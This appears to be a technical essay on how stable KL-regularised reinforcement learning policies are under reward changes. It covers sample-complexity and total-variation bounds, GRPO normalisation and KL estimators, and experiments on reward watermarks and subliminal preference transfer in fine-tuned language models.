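Liu works out how many samples it takes to make the resulting loss small. The rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1, there are $K$ pairs of a state and an action, and the learner can draw next states for any pair it likes. It draws $N$ for each, estimates the transition probabilities from the observed frequencies, and computes the optimal policy for the estimated environment. Write $L=1/(1-\gamma)$ for the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter. Once $N$ is larger than about $L$, the following holds with high probability, up to constants and logarithmic factors:

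$$\text{error in } Q^*\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{L^3}{N}},\qquad \text{loss}\;\lesssim\;\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{L^3}{N}},\;\frac{L^3}{\beta N}\right\}$$

If $e$ is the bound on the value error, the loss is at most the smaller of $e$ and $e^2/\beta$. The loss from keeping an old policy has a bound of the same form. When $e$ is larger than $\beta$, the bound on the loss is proportional to $e$, and quadrupling the data halves the bound. When $e$ is smaller than $\beta$, the bound is quadratic in $e$, and quadrupling the data cuts it to a quarter.

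The quadratic part comes from comparing the two policies in one state. The learned policy is the true optimal policy reweighted by $e^{f/\beta}$, where $f=\hat Q-Q^*$. Liu shows that when no value error exceeds $\beta/2$, the loss from this reweighting is at most $3/(4\beta)$ times the variance of $f$ over actions. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) has a similar one-step result for value estimates that are never too low, with the mean squared error in place of the variance.

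The power of $L$ in the bound depends on how the errors are summed over a trajectory. The squared value error is about $L^3/N$, so assuming the worst case at each of $L$ steps would give $L^4/(\beta N)$. But the Bellman equation relates the errors in successive states. Liu uses this relation to bound the sum of the variances by the variation in the total accumulated error, which removes a factor of $L$.

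To bring the loss below $\epsilon$, the method needs about

$$\frac{K L^3}{\epsilon\,\max\{\epsilon,\beta\}}$$

samples in total, plus a smaller term of about $KL$. The best earlier guarantee was the smaller of $KL^3/\epsilon^2$ and $KL^5/(\beta\epsilon)$. For a target of $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\beta=0.1$, the new formula gives a tenth of the $KL^3/\epsilon^2$ that learning without regularisation requires. This saving is only for someone who wants the regularised optimum. Anyone using the penalty merely as a tool for finding the highest-reward policy must choose $\beta$ smaller than $\epsilon$, and then the $1/\epsilon^2$ rate returns.

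Liu also proves that no method can do substantially better, even if it chooses each sample after seeing the previous ones, as long as $\epsilon$ is below roughly the smaller of $L$ and $L^2/\beta$. (Some such limit is necessary, because with a very large $\beta$ the reference policy is already good enough and no data are needed.) The hard case is a single choice between two loops that pay 1 per step. The agent falls out of each loop with a probability of about $1/L$ per step, slightly less for one loop than the other, and the learner must find out which is better. Let $g$ be the resulting gap in soft Q-values. Whatever probabilities the learner settles on, its losses in the two possible cases add up to at least

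$$2\beta\log\cosh\!\left(\frac{g}{2\beta}\right)$$

For small $g$ this is about $g^2/4\beta$, and for large $g$ it is about $g$, so one formula produces both regimes.

In simulations of this problem with $L=40$ and four values of $\beta$, the worst-case loss fell on average as $N^{-0.53}$ in the first regime and $N^{-1.01}$ in the second, close to the predicted $N^{-1/2}$ and $N^{-1}$. The loss stayed within a factor of 3.6 of the simple formula from $10^2$ to $3\times10^7$ samples per state-action pair. Liu also varied $L$ from 20 to 320 in the second regime and found that the loss multiplied by $\beta N$ grew as $L^{3.02}$, close to the predicted $L^3$. The environment has only five state-action pairs, so the simulations test the mathematics but provide little evidence about language models.

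Plain text needs no samples of this kind, because the effect of appending a token is already known. For agents with random tools, cubic growth is probably too pessimistic, because it comes from revisiting the same uncertain state and counting the same error each time. When Liu replaced each loop with a chain of distinct states that had the same probabilities, the growth dropped from $L^{3.07}$ to $L^{2.06}$. A language agent whose state includes its full history never returns to an earlier state, but it has far too many states to sample each one and usually has to learn from whatever data its developers have collected. For tabular problems with data of that kind, the best guarantee Liu lists, from *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026), grows as the seventh power of the horizon.

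## Do the tabular bounds hold for language model fine-tuning?

The total variation bound, $\tanh(\mathrm{span}(\delta)/4\beta)$, holds for responses of any length when the only reward comes at the end. Its derivation assumes that the policy can set the probabilities for each prompt separately, that training reaches the exact optimum, and that we know both the span and $\beta$. Fine-tuning a language model violates all of these assumptions to some degree. Some violations only weaken the bound, while others leave the length of the training run as the main limit on how far the policy moves.

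### No one can measure the largest reward change

Sampling shows the typical change in reward but can miss the largest, as the earlier example of a rare response showed. To infer the largest change from the typical one, we have to assume that two reward models that give similar rewards to common responses don't give very different rewards to rare ones.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, make this assumption precise. They suppose that the true reward belongs to a known family of functions and that a learner fits a member of the family to data. Let $\delta$ be the difference between any two members. For preference data, their coverage coefficient $D^2$ is the smallest number such that, for some offset $b(x)$,

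$$\big(\delta(x,y)-b(x)\big)^2 \;\le\; D^2\;\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(\delta(x',y')\big)\Big]$$

for every prompt and every response that the reference policy can produce. Write $s$ for the square root of the average variance on the right. The offset doesn't affect the span, so the span is at most $2Ds$, and the earlier bound becomes

$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\pi')\;\le\;\tanh\!\left(\frac{Ds}{2\beta}\right)$$

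A developer can estimate $s$ by sampling, but $D$ depends on the family of reward functions. If each response's reward could vary independently of the others, $D^2$ would be roughly one over the probability of the rarest response, and the bound would be useless for text. If the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features, $D^2$ can be as low as a multiple of $d$, but only if the reference policy's samples cover all directions of the feature space well.

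Even then, the worst-case bound is still large, at 0.92 for $D^2=1{,}000$, $s=0.01$ and $\beta=0.1$. If the variance of $\delta$ is the same on every prompt, the small-update formula, $\mathrm{Var}(\delta)/2\beta^2$, gives a KL divergence of only 0.005, so the TV distance is at most about 0.05.

Zhao and colleagues therefore use the worst case only to get started. Their main lemma bounds the loss from optimising the fitted reward instead of the true one by $1/\beta$ times the average squared error. The average is over responses from a policy trained on a mixture of the two rewards, so errors on responses that no such policy gives don't count. This suggests collecting data in two stages:

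1. Collect about $D^2/\beta^2$ labels on responses from the reference policy. This is enough to bring the reward error below $\beta$ everywhere, so the policy trained on this first reward model gives each response a probability within a constant factor of the one that matters.
2. Collect about $1/(\beta\epsilon)$ labels on responses from that intermediate policy, refit the reward model on all the data, and train again. The loss is then about $\epsilon$.

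Both counts also include a factor that depends on the size of the reward family, and preference labels add a factor of $e^B$, where $B$ is the largest possible reward. Earlier analyses needed about $C^2/\epsilon^2$ labels, where $C$ is the largest factor by which any policy's probability for a response can exceed the reference policy's. In the new method, coverage affects only the number of labels needed in the first stage, and that number doesn't grow as $\epsilon$ shrinks. Zhao and colleagues also prove that for small $\epsilon$ no method can use fewer labels than the smaller of $1/(\beta\epsilon)$ and $1/\epsilon^2$, apart from the same factor for the size of the family.

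Under a different condition, which covers only policies within a KL divergence of $2B/\beta$ from the reference, the method needs about $C'/(\beta\epsilon)$ labels, where $C'$ is the largest probability ratio among those policies, so coverage again multiplies the total number of labels.

With $\beta=0.1$, $D^2=1{,}000$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, the first stage takes 100,000 labels and the second 10,000, ignoring the other factors. Cutting $\beta$ to 0.01 multiplies the first number by 100 and the second by 10.

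These results concern the regularised objective, but we can convert them to distances between policies. The loss equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence to the true optimum, so a loss of 0.001 at $\beta=0.1$ means an average KL of 0.01 and, by Pinsker's inequality, an average TV of at most 0.07. If two teams each reach this loss with separately fitted reward models, their policies are within 0.14 of each other in TV on average. At $\beta=0.001$, the same loss allows an average KL of 1, and the argument no longer limits how far apart the two policies are.

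The average reward change also depends on which policy's responses are averaged. Suppose the root-mean-square change is 0.05 on responses from the reference policy, and the trained policy gives some responses up to 20 times as often as the reference policy does. The root-mean-square change on the trained policy's responses could then be as high as $0.05\sqrt{20}\approx0.22$. Heavy-tailed reward errors, which are rare but very large, are the hardest case for any guarantee based on an average.

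### At small $\beta$ the bound is empty

The table below shows the original bound for values of $\beta$ that people use or discuss. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.5 and 0.1, while Wolf and colleagues used 0.0001 in experiments with repeated retraining. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) mentions DAPO, a method that drops the penalty altogether and is meant for rewards that a rule can check.

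| $\beta$ | TV bound for a span of 0.1 | Largest span that guarantees a TV below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.004 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.0004 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.00004 |
| 0 | none | none |

Rounding error alone can exceed the last few limits, since bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, rounds values between 1 and 2 by up to 0.004. At $\beta=0.0001$, running the same reward model at a different precision could in principle give a completely different optimal policy.

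Trained models don't behave this erratically, largely because training stops long before it reaches that optimum. To see how stopping early limits the policy, consider an idealised method that starts from the reference policy. At each step it multiplies the probability of every response by

$$\exp\!\left(\eta\left(r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right)\right)$$

and renormalises, where $\eta$ is the step size. After $K$ steps, the policy is exactly the KL-regularised optimum for a larger regularisation strength,

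$$\beta_K=\frac{\beta}{1-(1-\eta\beta)^K}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{\eta K}\quad\text{when } \eta\beta K \text{ is small}$$

With $\eta=0.1$, $K=200$ and $\beta=0.0001$, the effective strength $\beta_K$ is 0.05, the same as it would be with no penalty. A reward model update with a span of 0.01 can then change the policy by a TV of at most 0.05. The product of step size and step count, $\eta K$, plays the role of $1/\beta$ here, so doubling the number of steps doubles the sensitivity.

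For tabular policies, this rule is known as natural policy gradient. It is impractical for language models because it requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. Developers instead use algorithms such as PPO, usually with small learning rates and only a few passes over the prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PPO as an approximate optimiser of the KL-regularised objective, with clipping and KL monitoring meant to limit the size of each update. All of these settings restrict how far the policy moves, but there is no known way to convert any of them into a value of $\beta$.

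Ordinary policy gradient also treats rare responses differently. As in the result from Sinha and colleagues, it changes each response's score in proportion to its probability, so a rare response moves slowly however high its reward. Recall the response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 that took over the optimal policy when its reward rose by $15\beta$. A run that samples 12 responses per prompt has about a 0.12% chance of seeing that response even once, so the trained policy would probably never find it. (If similar responses are possible on all of 30,000 prompts, the run would see about 36 of them, and the network might well learn the pattern.)

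### The speed of training depends on the variance of the reward

If training stops early, two reward models can give different policies simply because one of them trains the policy faster. The gradient of expected reward is a covariance:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}\big(r,\;\nabla\log\pi\big)$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the length of the gradient of the expected reward is at most the standard deviation of the reward times the root-mean-square length of $\nabla\log\pi$. A reward model that gives nearly the same score to everything the policy currently produces therefore provides almost no gradient, even if it ranks the responses perfectly.

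Razin and colleagues prove that if the gradient starts small, it can't grow quickly, because the higher derivatives of the objective are small too. If $V$ is the average variance of the reward under the initial policy, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least a constant times $V^{-1/3}$. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this lower bound tenfold. The result applies to both the reward used in training and the true reward, and it covers any network that produces tokens through a softmax. The constant depends on the response length, the regularisation strength and how sharply the network's outputs respond to its parameters.

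A reward model's ranking accuracy doesn't show whether it has this problem. For tabular policies, Razin and colleagues construct a perfectly accurate reward model with which training takes arbitrarily long to improve the true reward, because all the likely responses get almost equal scores. They also construct one that ranks almost every pair wrongly but improves the true reward quickly, because one good response gets a much higher score than all the others. More generally, at almost any level of accuracy, training is fast with some reward models and very slow with others. Which ones are fast depends on the initial policy, since a reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's usual responses but not to another's.

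The experiment tested the tabular bounds on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. A larger reward model provided the ground-truth reward in place of human judgement and labelled the training pairs. Five reward models were trained on different mixtures of pairs, with the share of prompts using responses from the initial policy ranging from 0 to 100%. A sixth was built by compressing the score differences of the ground-truth reward while keeping its rankings. All rewards were on the same scale.

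The compressed reward had perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the five trained reward models. Those models ranked just 59% to 66% of the initial policy's response pairs correctly, yet training on them raised the ground-truth reward faster. After one pass over the prompts, a reward model's variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in its own reward and 0.83 with the gain in ground-truth reward. Accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of $-0.28$ with the ground-truth gain, and the average of accuracy and variance was the best predictor of that gain, at 0.94. There are too few reward models to read much into the exact coefficients, but the compressed reward clearly shows that accuracy alone doesn't determine how fast the ground-truth reward rises.

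For the first couple of passes, training directly on the ground-truth reward was also slower than training on a learned reward with a higher variance. With enough training on a learned reward, however, the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner and could even fall. When the developer stops training can therefore affect how far two reward models' policies differ and which policy is better.

High variance does not guarantee a large gain in the ground-truth reward. In a second experiment with four public reward models, one model had the highest variance for every initial policy and produced the largest gain in its own reward. But it was inaccurate, and the gain in the ground-truth reward was not correspondingly large.

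The same covariance formula applies to a reward update. Suppose two runs start from the same policy, one with reward $r$ and the other with $r+\delta$. Their first gradients differ by $\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(\delta,\nabla\log\pi)$, so the runs separate at a rate limited by the standard deviation of $\delta$ on the responses the current policy gives. This limit doesn't depend on the span or on $\beta$. After that, each run samples from its own policy, and differences between their samples can move the runs further apart.

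### The $\beta$ in the settings may not be the $\beta$ in the formula

When GRPO standardises the rewards in a group of responses, it divides them by their standard deviation $\sigma$. It keeps the KL penalty as a separate term, as Liu and colleagues show, so the division leaves the penalty alone. If we treat $\sigma$ as fixed for one update, the gradient is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\nabla\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(\nabla\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\sigma\,\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)$$

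The effective regularisation strength in raw reward units is therefore $\beta\sigma$, which varies by prompt. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and incorrect ones 0, $\sigma$ is 0.5 when the policy succeeds half the time and about 0.1 when it succeeds 1% of the time. A given difference in reward then has about five times as much weight relative to the penalty on the harder prompt.

Multiplying all rewards by a constant now has no effect, since $\sigma$ changes by the same factor. Other updates, however, can weaken the influence of reward differences they leave unchanged. Suppose the rewards on some prompt have a standard deviation of 0.02, and an update subtracts 5 from the reward of the one response in ten that breaks a formatting rule. The standard deviation rises to about 1.5, which makes the effective KL penalty 75 times stronger. Until the policy learns to follow the rule, the old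 reward differences between the other responses have little effect on it.

The penalty itself is another source of trouble, because training code has to estimate it from samples. Write $L=\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x))$ for the log-ratio of a sampled response. There are three common estimates of the KL divergence:

$$k_1=L,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12L^2,\qquad k_3=e^{-L}-1+L$$

Liu and colleagues argue that estimators of the KL penalty should be judged by their gradients, because training uses the gradient of the penalty rather than its value. Programmers have often preferred $k_3$ because its value is correct on average and often has low variance. The correct gradient is the average of $L\,\nabla\log\pi$, which one gets by subtracting $\beta k_1$ from the reward, as PPO implementations typically do, or by using $k_2$ as a separate loss.

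When $k_1$ is used as a separate loss, its expected gradient is the average of $\nabla\log\pi$, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. The loss therefore adds noise to the gradient without regularising the policy, even when $\beta$ is nonzero.

GRPO uses $k_3$ as a separate loss, which replaces the log-ratio $L$ in the gradient with $1-e^{-L}$. The two are nearly equal when the policy is close to the reference. But for a response that is 100 times as likely under the policy as under the reference, the correct factor is 4.6 and GRPO's is 0.99. For a response that is 100 times less likely, the factors are $-4.6$ and $-99$. GRPO's penalty is therefore too weak on responses that have become much more likely and too strong on those that have become much less likely.

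Treat the response as a single choice and take samples from the current policy. A little algebra then shows that the $k_3$ gradient is exactly the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, the divergence in the opposite direction. The optimum is no longer an exponential tilt but

$$\pi(y|x)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}{\lambda-r(x,y)}$$

where $\lambda$ exceeds every reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. An update no longer shifts the log odds of two responses by $(\delta(y)-\delta(y'))/\beta$, so the exact identities and the bounds built on them don't carry over.

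The two complications interact. The table shows the success rate at which the reward and the penalty balance for a correct-or-incorrect reward, $\beta=0.1$, and a reference policy that succeeds 1% of the time. Here $\sigma$ is the exact standard deviation under the current policy.

| Penalty gradient | Raw reward | Reward divided by $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ($k_1$ in the reward, or $k_2$ as loss) | 99.6% | 100% |
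| $k_3$ as loss | 90.1% | 99.0% |

The top right cell has no balance point below 100%, because $\sigma$ shrinks as the policy improves, which also shrinks the effective penalty. The failure rates in the bottom row differ by a factor of ten, even though the reward, reference policy and $\beta$ are the same.

Many algorithms take several gradient steps on one batch of responses, so after the first step the samples come from a slightly outdated policy. PPO corrects for this by reweighting, and the correction also applies to a KL penalty included in the reward. Liu and colleagues report that implementations with a separate KL loss commonly omit the correction for that loss, which biases the gradient further.

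### A change on one prompt moves the policy on others

The tabular bound for a prompt depends only on the reward change $\delta$ for that prompt. If $\delta$ is zero, the optimal policy for that prompt stays the same. A language model uses one set of parameters for all prompts, so training on one prompt alters its answers to the rest.

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) shows that, to first order, a single gradient step changes the next-token log-probabilities in any context by a sum over all training prompts. Each term is proportional to the learning rate, the reward, and a measure of how similarly the network processes the training prompt and the context in question. If two first steps start from the same policy, one with each reward, the KL terms cancel and the resulting changes differ by the same sum with $\delta$ in place of the reward. This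 difference can be nonzero in a context where $\delta$ is zero.

Tomihari compared the feature vectors that the final layer uses to compute token scores, across pairs of unrelated samples. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, and it averaged 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. When these similarities are never negative, one component of the update favours the rewarded token in any new context. An update that rewards apologies in refusals could therefore make the word "sorry" more likely elsewhere. The other component depends on how the features change and can distinguish contexts better.

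*Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) uses a related first-order estimate to select training prompts. A small step on one prompt changes the objective on another by roughly the learning rate times the inner product of their gradients. A developer could compute the same quantity to predict which prompts a reward update is likely to affect, but the estimate would only hold for the next few steps.

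A bound averaged over prompts can survive where the per-prompt bound fails. Suppose the set of policies that the model can represent is convex: for any two policies in it, the policy that averages their probabilities is also in it. Let $\pi$ and $\pi'$ be the best policies in the set for the old and new rewards. The KL penalty makes the objective curve downwards, so each policy beats the other on its own reward by at least $2\beta$ times the average squared TV distance between them. Adding the two inequalities gives

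$$4\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{TV}_x^2\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\delta]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\delta]\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{TV}_x\,\mathrm{span}_x(\delta)\big]$$

where $\mathrm{TV}_x$ and $\mathrm{span}_x(\delta)$ are the values for prompt $x$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{TV}_x^2\big]}\;\le\;\frac{1}{4\beta}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{span}_x(\delta)^2\big]}$$

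This is the linear tabular bound with root-mean-square averages on both sides. If an update has a span of 0.2 on 1% of prompts and zero on the rest, then at $\beta=0.1$ the root-mean-square TV is at most 0.05. The policy may change on any prompt, including the other 99%, but it can't change much on all of them. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (Shen, Yang and Chen, 2024) also relies on a convex policy class to get a bound proportional to $1/\beta$. That bound is in terms of the reward model's parameters and applies to multi-step decisions.

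The policies that a neural network can represent don't generally form a convex set, because averaging two networks' weights doesn't average their probabilities. Without convexity, a small reward change can make the optimal policy jump at any $\beta$. As an artificial example, suppose the reference gives two equally rewarded responses 50% each, but the network can't give the first a probability between 20% and 80%. The 20% and 80% policies are then equally good, and an arbitrarily small bonus for the first response makes the 80% policy the only optimum. Large networks are much more flexible than this, but their objectives can have many separate optima, and a small reward change might lead training to a different one.

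Proofs about training with a changing reward usually assume that such jumps don't happen. Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, study algorithms that adjust the reward's parameters while a policy adapts. They write the policy's optimal parameters as a function $\theta^*$ of the reward's parameters $\omega$ and assume that $\|\nabla\theta^*(\omega)\|\le C_\theta$ near every reward that the algorithm visits. They note that without this kind of stability, the response "may jump or bifurcate".

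Saxena and colleagues assume, in part, that the objective has nonzero curvature in every direction of parameter space at the optimum. Large networks usually violate this, since many changes to the weights leave the outputs the same. Those directions are harmless, but a nearly flat direction that does affect the outputs would make $C_\theta$ very large. They also allow for a network that can't represent the exact optimum, but this adds an error to their guarantee, and more training doesn't remove it.

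To turn a bound on parameters into a bound on behaviour, one needs a second constant. *PARL* (2023) bounds the TV distance between two distributions over trajectories of $T$ steps by $T\ell/2$ times the distance between their parameters, where $\ell$ is a Lipschitz constant for the policy. Combining the two gives

$$\mathrm{TV}\;\le\;\frac{T\,\ell\,C_\theta}{2}\,\|\Delta\omega\|$$

for a small change $\Delta\omega$ in the reward's parameters. Unlike the tabular bound for a single reward at the end, this one grows with the length of the response. Nobody has measured $\ell$ or $C_\theta$ for a large language model in a way that would make it informative.

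In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) derive a stability condition that involves similar quantities. Their policy learns from human preferences through self-play, without a reward model, so its target changes whenever the policy does. They prove convergence if $\beta m\ge G^2$, where $G$ is the policy's sensitivity to its parameters and $m$ measures how strongly the gradient grows with the distance from the optimal value. They warn that training may be unstable with a weaker penalty.

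When the reward and the policy use the same fixed features, the change in the optimal policy can be bounded explicitly in terms of the change in the reward's parameters. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards of the form $\langle\omega,\phi(x,y)\rangle$, where $\phi$ is a feature vector of length at most $c$, and policies that tilt the reference by an exponential of the same features. This policy class contains the exact optimum, so the per-prompt bound holds even though prompts share parameters. Changing the weights by $\Delta\omega$ produces a reward change with a span of at most $2c\|\Delta\omega\|$, so the optimal policy moves by a TV distance of at most $c\|\Delta\omega\|/2\beta$ on every prompt.

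Li and colleagues keep the reward fixed and study how the policy depends on the training prompts. With enough varied prompts, the true weights are, with high probability, the only stationary point within the region they consider, and replacing one prompt then does not change the optimum. When the prompts leave some features uncovered, two policies can both be optimal on the training prompts but differ on others. If the uncovered part shrinks as the number of training prompts $n$ grows, the loss on new prompts is then of order $n^{-1/2}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. A language model's features change during training, so these guarantees apply to it only loosely.

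### Which bounds survive

The tabular bounds still hold exactly for a system that reweights samples instead of training. The system draws a list of responses from the reference policy, scores them, and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. For a given list, changing the reward model shifts the distribution of this choice by at most $\tanh(\mathrm{span}(\delta)/4\beta)$. The span covers only the responses on the list, so one can compute it. The bounds also hold exactly for the idealised multiplicative method, with $\beta_K$ in place of $\beta$, and for policies that share fixed features with the reward.

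Zhao and colleagues' guarantee limits the average loss over prompts if the reward family has good coverage and the policy reaches the optimum for the fitted reward. The root-mean-square bound limits the average TV distance over prompts if the policy class is convex. The loss or TV distance on an individual prompt can still be large.

For a network trained for a limited time with PPO or GRPO, especially at a small $\beta$, the formulas give at most the direction of the policy's change. Features associated with a higher $\delta$ on the policy's own samples should become more common, and a larger update or a longer run should usually increase the change. Its size depends on the learning rate, the number of steps, the normalisation and the KL estimator, so measuring it requires training on both rewards.

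## How much do trained models move when only the reward is changed?

Researchers can measure the effect of a reward update by training the same starting model once on each reward and comparing the results. The two runs also differ by chance, so a convincing experiment repeats both with several random seeds. Not all published experiments do this.

### A five-point adjustment to a 100-point score

Li and colleagues controlled their comparison carefully because they wanted their reward watermark to be detectable. Their evaluator was a language model that scored each response from 0 to 100. For the watermarked runs, they instructed it to adjust any score of at least 60, adding 5 points if the response used the favoured form and subtracting 5 if it used the other. One experiment favoured double over single quotation marks in Python code, and another favoured "Therefore" over "So" in the last paragraph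 of a mathematical solution.

The team trained two student models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, using GRPO with 16 responses per prompt, one pass over the prompts and $\beta=0.04$. For each of four seeds, it trained one model on the adjusted scores and a matched model on the ordinary scores. It then gave both models new problems and compared how often their correct answers took the favoured form, leaving out answers whose form was unclear. The table shows the average differences in percentage points.

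| Student | Test problems | Shift towards favoured form | Change in task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | HumanEval+ (code) | 17.7 | +2.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | MBPP+ (code) | 33.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | GSM8K (maths) | 43.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | SVAMP (maths) | 64.9 | +1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | HumanEval+ (code) | 9.8 | +1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | MBPP+ (code) | 10.9 | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | GSM8K (maths) | 6.0 | +0.7 |
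| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | SVAMP (maths) | 11.8 | −0.3 |

The standard deviation of the shift across seeds was at most 3.1 points, so chance can't explain the results. A larger set of runs confirms this. In two settings where the evaluator favoured four features at once, the team trained 100 comparison models per setting, half on ordinary scores and half on scores that favoured unrelated features. Each model gained a point for every correct answer in a favoured form and lost one for every correct answer in the opposite form. The highest score among the comparison models was 1.15 per 100 problems in one setting and 1.50 in the other, while the eight watermarked models scored between 6.6 and 8.3.

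The exact sizes of the shifts are less certain, for two reasons. First, the team tested the models at temperature zero, where they always pick the most probable token. If a model's probability of writing "Therefore" rose from 45% to 55% on every problem, the measured shift would be 100 percentage points, although the total variation distance for that choice would be only 0.1. Second, the evaluator applied the adjustment itself while producing a single score. It may not have added or subtracted exactly 5 points each time, and the extra instruction may have changed its scores in other ways.

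Changing the reward can also shift how a model solves problems, not just surface features of its answers. A third student, Qwen3-30B-A3B, received scores from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that favoured certain solution strategies, such as one way of organising a dynamic programme over another, or coordinate-free geometry over coordinate geometry. It trained on 10,000 problems from two datasets, and the team tested it on six others. The favoured strategies became 14.8 to 19.1 points more common in code and 8.9 to 11.6 points more common in mathematics, while accuracy rose by 0.2 to 0.6 points. The learned preference therefore carried over to new problems. Across nine pairings of student and evaluator, the average shift ranged from 7.6 to 15.4 points.

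### Larger adjustments and the log-odds prediction

The team also varied the size of the adjustment for the 30-billion-parameter student.

| Adjustment, out of 100 | Shift towards favoured strategies | Change in task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | within 0.1 of zero |
| 2.5 | 11.5 | within 0.1 of zero |
| 5 | 15.4 | +0.5 |
| 10 | 17.2 | −0.35 |

This is close to the test suggested earlier for a policy cliff, and it found no cliff. An adjustment one tenth the size of the largest produced about a quarter of the largest shift, and the shift grew steadily between those two points.

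For two good responses that differ only in form, the log-odds identity predicts that the log odds will change by twice the adjustment divided by $\beta$. On the raw 100-point scale, even the one-point adjustment gives $2/0.04=50$, so the model would use the favoured form almost every time. Li and colleagues intend the formula only as a qualitative guide, but its prediction is still much too large after allowing for GRPO's standardisation. If the scores in a group have a standard deviation of 10 points, the effective regularisation strength is 0.4 and the predicted change is 5, enough to take a form from 50% to 99.3%. If we treat the measured shares as probabilities, a shift of 4.2 percentage points needs a change in log odds of only about 0.17. The identity predicts the direction correctly, but after 200 updates the model was still far from the optimum.

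Standardisation might also explain why the shift levels off. Suppose that half the responses in a group take each form, that the adjustment is $\pm d$, and that all other differences in score have a standard deviation of $s$. After standardisation, the average gap between the two forms is

$$\frac{2d}{\sqrt{s^2+d^2}}$$

which can't exceed 2 however large the adjustment is. With $s=5$, the four adjustments produce gaps in the ratio 1 : 2.3 : 3.6 : 4.6, and the measured shifts are in the ratio 1 : 2.7 : 3.7 : 4.1. I have chosen the value of $s$ to fit, so this is only suggestive. The ceiling on the score may contribute too, since a response that already scores 98 can gain at most 2 points.

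### What happens when the old reward returns

The team then trained the watermarked models and their matched partners further without the watermark. After 1,024 steps of ordinary instruction tuning, Llama's two mathematical shifts had fallen only from 43.6 to 39.2 points and from 64.9 to 58.4 points. The larger student's strategy shift stayed at about 15 points. Further GRPO on unadjusted scores left Llama's shifts almost unchanged, while the larger student's shift rose to 18.7 points under a different evaluator.

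The theory predicts that the shift will persist after the reward stops favouring it. The further GRPO runs used each model's own starting checkpoint as the KL reference, so the reference was now the watermarked model. If the unadjusted scores are equal for the two forms, the optimal policy keeps them in the same proportions as the reference. To get the old policy back, a developer would have to restore the old reference as well as the old reward.

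Deliberately removing the shift worked better. The larger student's shift fell to 7.2 points after 2,048 steps of fine-tuning on data that showed both sides of each feature equally often, and to 1.8 points after GRPO with the adjustment reversed.

### Much smaller differences between rewards

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether a much fainter difference in reward has an effect. They trained student models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, to write lists of invented words or of numbers. The reward was the log-likelihood that a judge assigned to the list, and the judge was a copy of the student's starting model that had been prompted or fine-tuned to like one animal. For every seed, they trained two students that differed only in the judge's animal, for example elephants and tigers. After 80 updates, they compared the probabilities each student assigned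 to the two animal names in questions about preferences.

The experiment covered 46 combinations of student, judge type, list type and animal pair, with 8 to 28 pairs of runs for each. In 17 combinations, the students moved towards their own judge's animal at a 5% false discovery rate, and one more narrowly missed that threshold. The shifts were small, typically changing the ratio between the two names' likelihoods by about 7%, and the students' sampled answers hardly changed.

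Both students in a pair also changed in ways unrelated to animals, such as learning the list format. The spread of this shared movement was 1.4 to 8.5 times the size of the animal effect, so comparing one trained student with the starting model would have shown mostly the shared movement.

Kim and Choi also confirmed that the reward difference was the cause. In two of the combinations, they scored every list with both judges and trained on the average score, which removes only the difference between the judges. The animal effect disappeared, although the policy moved just as far overall.

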